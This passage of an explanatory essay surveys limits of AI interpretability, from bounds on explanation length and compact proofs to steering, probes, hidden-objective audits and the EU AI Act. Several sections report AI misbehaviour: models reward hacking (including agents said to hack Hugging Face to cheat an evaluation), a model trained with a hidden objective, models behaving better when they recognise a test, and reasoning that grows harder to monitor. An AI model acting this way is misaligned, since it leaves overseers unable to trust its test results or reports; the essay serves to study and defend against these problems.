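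However, the error could be on a single input that nobody ever uses. Trained networks are also far from random functions. A network that adds perfectly modulo 113 gives the same answers as a one-line program, however many weights it has. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody knows how short an exact explanation of a language model could be.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the argument. For a model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, they prove that, apart from small correction terms,

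length of explanation − log₂(probability of the right answer) ≥ shortest description of the right answer, given the question

All lengths are in bits. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a computer can use it to calculate the model's probability for any answer to any precision. The inequality holds because such an explanation can help compress the right answer. Given the model's probabilities, we need only about −log₂ p more bits to identify an answer with probability p. The explanation and those extra bits together describe the right answer, so their total length can't be less than the length of its shortest description.

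Suppose the right output for a request is an image that takes at least a million bits to describe, and a model gives that image a probability of 2 to the power −600,000. A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour for that request must take about 400,000 bits, or roughly 57,000 characters of plain text. Suzuki and Wang conclude that no explanation of a capable model in a complex environment can be both completely faithful and short enough to understand, and that AI governance should assume explanations are incomplete.

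The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. An answer's shortest description is never much longer than the answer itself, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the model's output. For a tank classifier that answers with one word, it sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. Rao's argument is more relevant to this classifier because it concerns explanations that have to work for every photograph.

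Both papers suggest getting around these limits by explaining only what matters for the purpose. Rao proves that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model. In the two-switch network, the unit that detects both switches stays at zero unless both are on. The explanation "the network adds its inputs" is therefore exact when at most one switch is on, but wrong when both are on.

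Allowing small errors helps less when there are many inputs. For functions with limited slopes, Rao's bound on the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, much like the number of grid points needed to store the memory foam.

A restricted explanation also depends on people knowing which questions matter. The tank classifier's owners would probably have asked how it responded to gun barrels and turrets, and a short, accurate answer could have left out the clouds.

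### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Length in bits does not measure what people can understand. A short program can be baffling, and an expert may pick up a pattern that nobody can put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind network that plays better than they do. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

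AlphaZero compares possible sequences of moves before it plays. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in its activations. For each concept, they looked for a direction that used as few neurons as possible and along which the activations were at least as high at every step of the chosen sequence as in the rejected ones.

They then kept only the concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know them, which removed 97.6%. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because a comparison with human games showed that these concepts were not new enough.

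Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the scores, which correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth:

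| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. This is promising, but easier puzzles in the second test could explain a gain of one or two. The researchers' student networks had improved more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether they learned a particular concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. The 2025 paper says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

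It is also unclear exactly what the players learned, because they studied examples instead of definitions. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to keep attacking the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen to its own back rank and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind this move as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.

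The results varied between concepts. One grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for a concept before the lesson and two afterwards. For another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned. They never saw the concepts that the earlier version of AlphaZero had failed to learn, and nobody knows how many of those a person could understand.

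## Whether explanation makes AI more reliable and controllable

A partial explanation of a capable model may still be useful, even if no explanation can be both complete and short. Researchers have used knowledge of a network's internals to guarantee its accuracy, steer its answers, detect its errors and look for goals its developers did not intend. To judge whether an explanation helped, we need to compare it with a simpler method, such as running the network many times and checking the answers.

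### A proof that a network picks the largest number

Tests on a sample of inputs don't show what a network does on the rest, but a proof can cover all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

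The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. If the input is a sequence of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which a computer can check. Adding a fifth number raises the total to over a billion. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts.

A shorter proof has to use what the researchers know about the network's method, which is simple. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. In the sequence (20, 7, 22, 3), the 22 gets about 92% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 22. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains only numbers that small.

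Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't push this network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. Take the sequence (30, 12, 45, 20). The largest number is 45, and the last number, 20, has a special role because the network makes its prediction at that position. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on (30, 30, 45, 20), (12, 12, 45, 20) and the other sequences that combine 45 and 20 with just one other number, it must also be right on (30, 12, 45, 20). They therefore only had to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144.

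They shortened the proof further by treating all the clearly smaller numbers as one group and assuming the worst case within it:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

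The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee drops because a short proof considers parts of the network separately and assumes the worst about each. Suppose one part gives the right answer a lead of 10 points when the last number is even and none when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. Together they always give a lead of 10. A short proof can guarantee only a lead of 0, because it assumes the last number is odd for the first part and even for the second, which can't both be true.

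*Evaluating Explanations* recommends grading explanations with this kind of proof, since a good explanation should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. The experiment gives some support for this. Proofs that relied on a simplified version of the attention pattern generally gave stronger guarantees for networks that were closer to that version.

### Why noise blocks larger proofs

The attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the rest looks like noise. Gross and colleagues could ignore most of this noise if they multiplied the tables first. When they saved work by simplifying each table before multiplying, they had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The calculated error was then orders of magnitude larger than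 the real one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

A sum of 100 errors, each +1 or −1 at random, is typically about 10 away from zero, but in the worst case it is 100 away. If we multiply four 100-by-100 tables of random errors together, each of the three multiplications widens this gap about tenfold, so the worst case is about 1,000 times the typical one. A language model has dozens of layers, so the gap could be much larger. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. If so, this problem would limit explanation as well as proof.

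Random sampling is a strong alternative to the proofs. Testing these networks on ten thousand random sequences would almost certainly give their accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, without anyone needing to know how they work. Sampling is weak on rare failures, because an error that occurs once in a million inputs has only a 1% chance of appearing among ten thousand. But the short proofs don't rule out such errors either, since a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 800,000 wrong answers.

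### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this project, has since turned from strict proofs to estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal it adopted in 2025, which is to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks output. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

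If a neuron computes max(0, z), where z follows the standard normal distribution, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06. ARC's method extends the formula-based approach to a whole network. It starts from the distribution of the inputs, calculates the approximate distribution of the activations in the first layer, uses that to calculate the second, and so on, without running the network on any input.

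ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks of a given depth, its method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy once the layers are wide enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling, but it often took longer to run because the researchers had not adapted it to the hardware.

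The results for rare events matter more for safety. The method could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 10,000 samples. A sample of that size would probably not contain the event.

However, these networks have random weights, so they have not learned anything. The method assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and corrects for the simplest deviations. Training can make other, specific deviations important, and ARC does not yet have a way to find and track them, which it expects to be much harder. In its earlier work on trained networks, methods that used the internals beat plain sampling, but the best ones searched for inputs likely to trigger the event and weighted each one appropriately.

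### Steering along a concept direction

People can also use a network's internals to change its answers, usually by finding a direction in activation space for a concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their average activations are (3, 2) for frightened texts and (1, 2) for calm ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction for fear is (1, 0). Adding a positive multiple of this direction to the layer's activations while the model writes should make the text more fearful. The same direction can also detect fear. A new text with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8 along it, close to the frightened average of 3.

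This is the simplest of five methods that *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists for finding concept directions. The most elaborate uses the average gradient outer product, the table of slopes that shows which inputs a network responds to. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a kernel machine to predict from a model's activations how strongly a concept was present. They then calculated this table for the kernel machine and took the directions that most affected its predictions.

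They applied the method to language models from the Llama and Gemma families and 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Predictors built on the models' activations detected false or toxic text more accurately than language models, including GPT-4o, that judged the text directly. Some of that advantage may come from training the predictors on labelled examples of the task.

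Steering too hard can ruin the text, so a fair test has to measure the quality of the text as well as whether the concept appears. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), researchers steered models on 1,035 pairs of features, with 24 neutral prompts for each pair. The added vector was 10%, 25% or 50% as long as a typical activation vector. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the prompt and for fluency. The researchers combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so an answer that scored 0 on any of the three got 0 overall. The vectors steered all three model families they tried.

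Steering a model doesn't require much theory. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open models using the output directions of single neurons, which the models already contain. This worked about as well as trained methods. A concept direction lets people control a model, but it doesn't explain how the model forms the concept or what else depends on it.

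### Simple probes against sparse dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and usually computes a weighted sum of them. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A sparse dictionary is a much more ambitious attempt to divide all the activations into meaningful features. One might therefore expect a detector built from these features to work better on new kinds of input, since it should respond to the meaning of a request rather than to accidental patterns in the training examples.

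In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite when they compared both approaches at recognising harmful requests (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). A simple probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. The best single dictionary feature did much worse. Combining about 20 features worked well on familiar requests, but clearly less well than the probe on new ones. One likely reason is that the dictionary loses some of the information in the activations, while the probe can use all of it.

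Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Developers can also use probes to detect newer problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Two months later, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported that an internal signal accompanies such cheating and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

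A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for. A probe for gun barrels would have missed the weather detector in the tank story. If dictionaries and other explanatory methods have an advantage, it should appear in searches for problems that nobody has yet identified.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested this kind of search in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an unwanted goal. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general goal of getting high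 scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included dictionary features, conversations with the model and searches through the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. A developer auditing its own model would have both, but an outside auditor might not.

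*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the text has to contain information about what the activations represent. In an automated test of finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than the alternatives, and they could succeed without the training data.

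The training does not force the texts to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a code that looks like English but means something else, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with independent methods.

Some of those findings came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. Developers publish such audits in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. Internal evidence mostly plays a supporting role in these documents. It can suggest why a model did something odd or reveal something its answers don't mention. The auditors used the tool and found signs that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated, even when it didn't write this.

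### When a model considers that it is being tested

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. The test results were accurate, but they did not show how the cars ran on the road. Test results can mislead in the same way for a language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to do so.

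In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. During safety tests, the model often said that it might be under test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions in its activations connected with recognising tests, it misbehaved more often in some of them. So part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test, which the researchers could not have established from its answers alone.

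The problem has grown since then. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering this doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but when it happens in nearly every run, testers have very few runs that show how the model behaves when it isn't considering whether it's being evaluated.

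Developers also monitor models during use, typically by having another AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI had predicted such a decline in May, in *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

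One cause is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of the relevant computation appears in the text, monitors that read activations become more valuable.

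### Two teams change course

Despite this need, two of the best-known large interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by dividing them into parts, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

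Both teams still study what happens inside models. Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was computing when it acted, and they can make progress on this without explaining the rest of the network.

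ARC is pursuing mechanistic explanations instead. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director calls this search an ambitious attempt to deal with "the core difficulties in alignment head-on". Such explanations could help with failures that no probe has been trained to recognise and no test has triggered. The practical objection is that ARC's estimates don't yet work on trained networks, and frontier models are already in use.

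### What the law asks for

European law requires some transparency from AI systems, but much less than a theory of how they work. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, as in Zednik's bank example. Such a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as the bank.

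The supplier must also provide clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Information that helps explain particular outputs is required only where applicable.

For the loan network, the instructions might say that a score above 0.7 means a high risk, that the network misjudged 6% of applicants in tests, that it was less accurate for people under 25, and that an employee must review every refusal. The supplier could write these instructions after running the network and comparing its scores with what borrowers later did, without knowing what any neuron does. Even the regulator's question about foreign birthplaces can be tested directly by changing the birthplace on many applications and seeing whether the scores change.

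These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The law also entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. This explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the network's internal computation.

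This approach is reasonable for a bank employee who has to use a score properly. But it does little to help an engineer remove an unwanted effect, and it relies on tests that resemble real use.

### Understanding and control can come apart

Fully understanding a system does not guarantee that people can predict and control it. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The rule is fully known, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error in the tenth decimal place makes the prediction useless after about 33 steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos.

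A network on a computer has no such measurement error, because we can copy its weights and inputs exactly and run it again. But it is still hard to predict what an AI agent will do over a long task. Even if we understood every circuit perfectly, we wouldn't know all of the agent's future inputs, which may include web pages that haven't been written yet. Each output also affects what the agent reads next, and a small change in a web page or a user's wording might change what it does next.

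Chaotic systems can nevertheless be easy to control. The value 0.75 is a resting point of the rule, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but it is unstable. If x is 0.74, the next value is about 0.77, which is twice as far from 0.75. If we lower the 4 to 3.898 for that one step, the next value is almost exactly 0.75, and we can correct x again whenever it drifts. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in 1990 that such small, well-timed adjustments can control chaotic systems in general. The method requires knowing how the system behaves near the resting point and repeatedly measuring its state, but not predicting its distant future.

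People also often control things they don't understand well. Anaesthetists can keep patients unconscious and wake them again, although scientists still debate how the drugs produce unconsciousness. An AI agent that has no access to a bank account can't empty it, even if nobody knows what the agent's activations represent. People steer and retrain models successfully without knowing the whole mechanism they are changing.

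People may believe they have such control when they do not. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case about cyberattacks. They compared the models' neurons before and after this training and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the treated models scored lower on questions about the subject.
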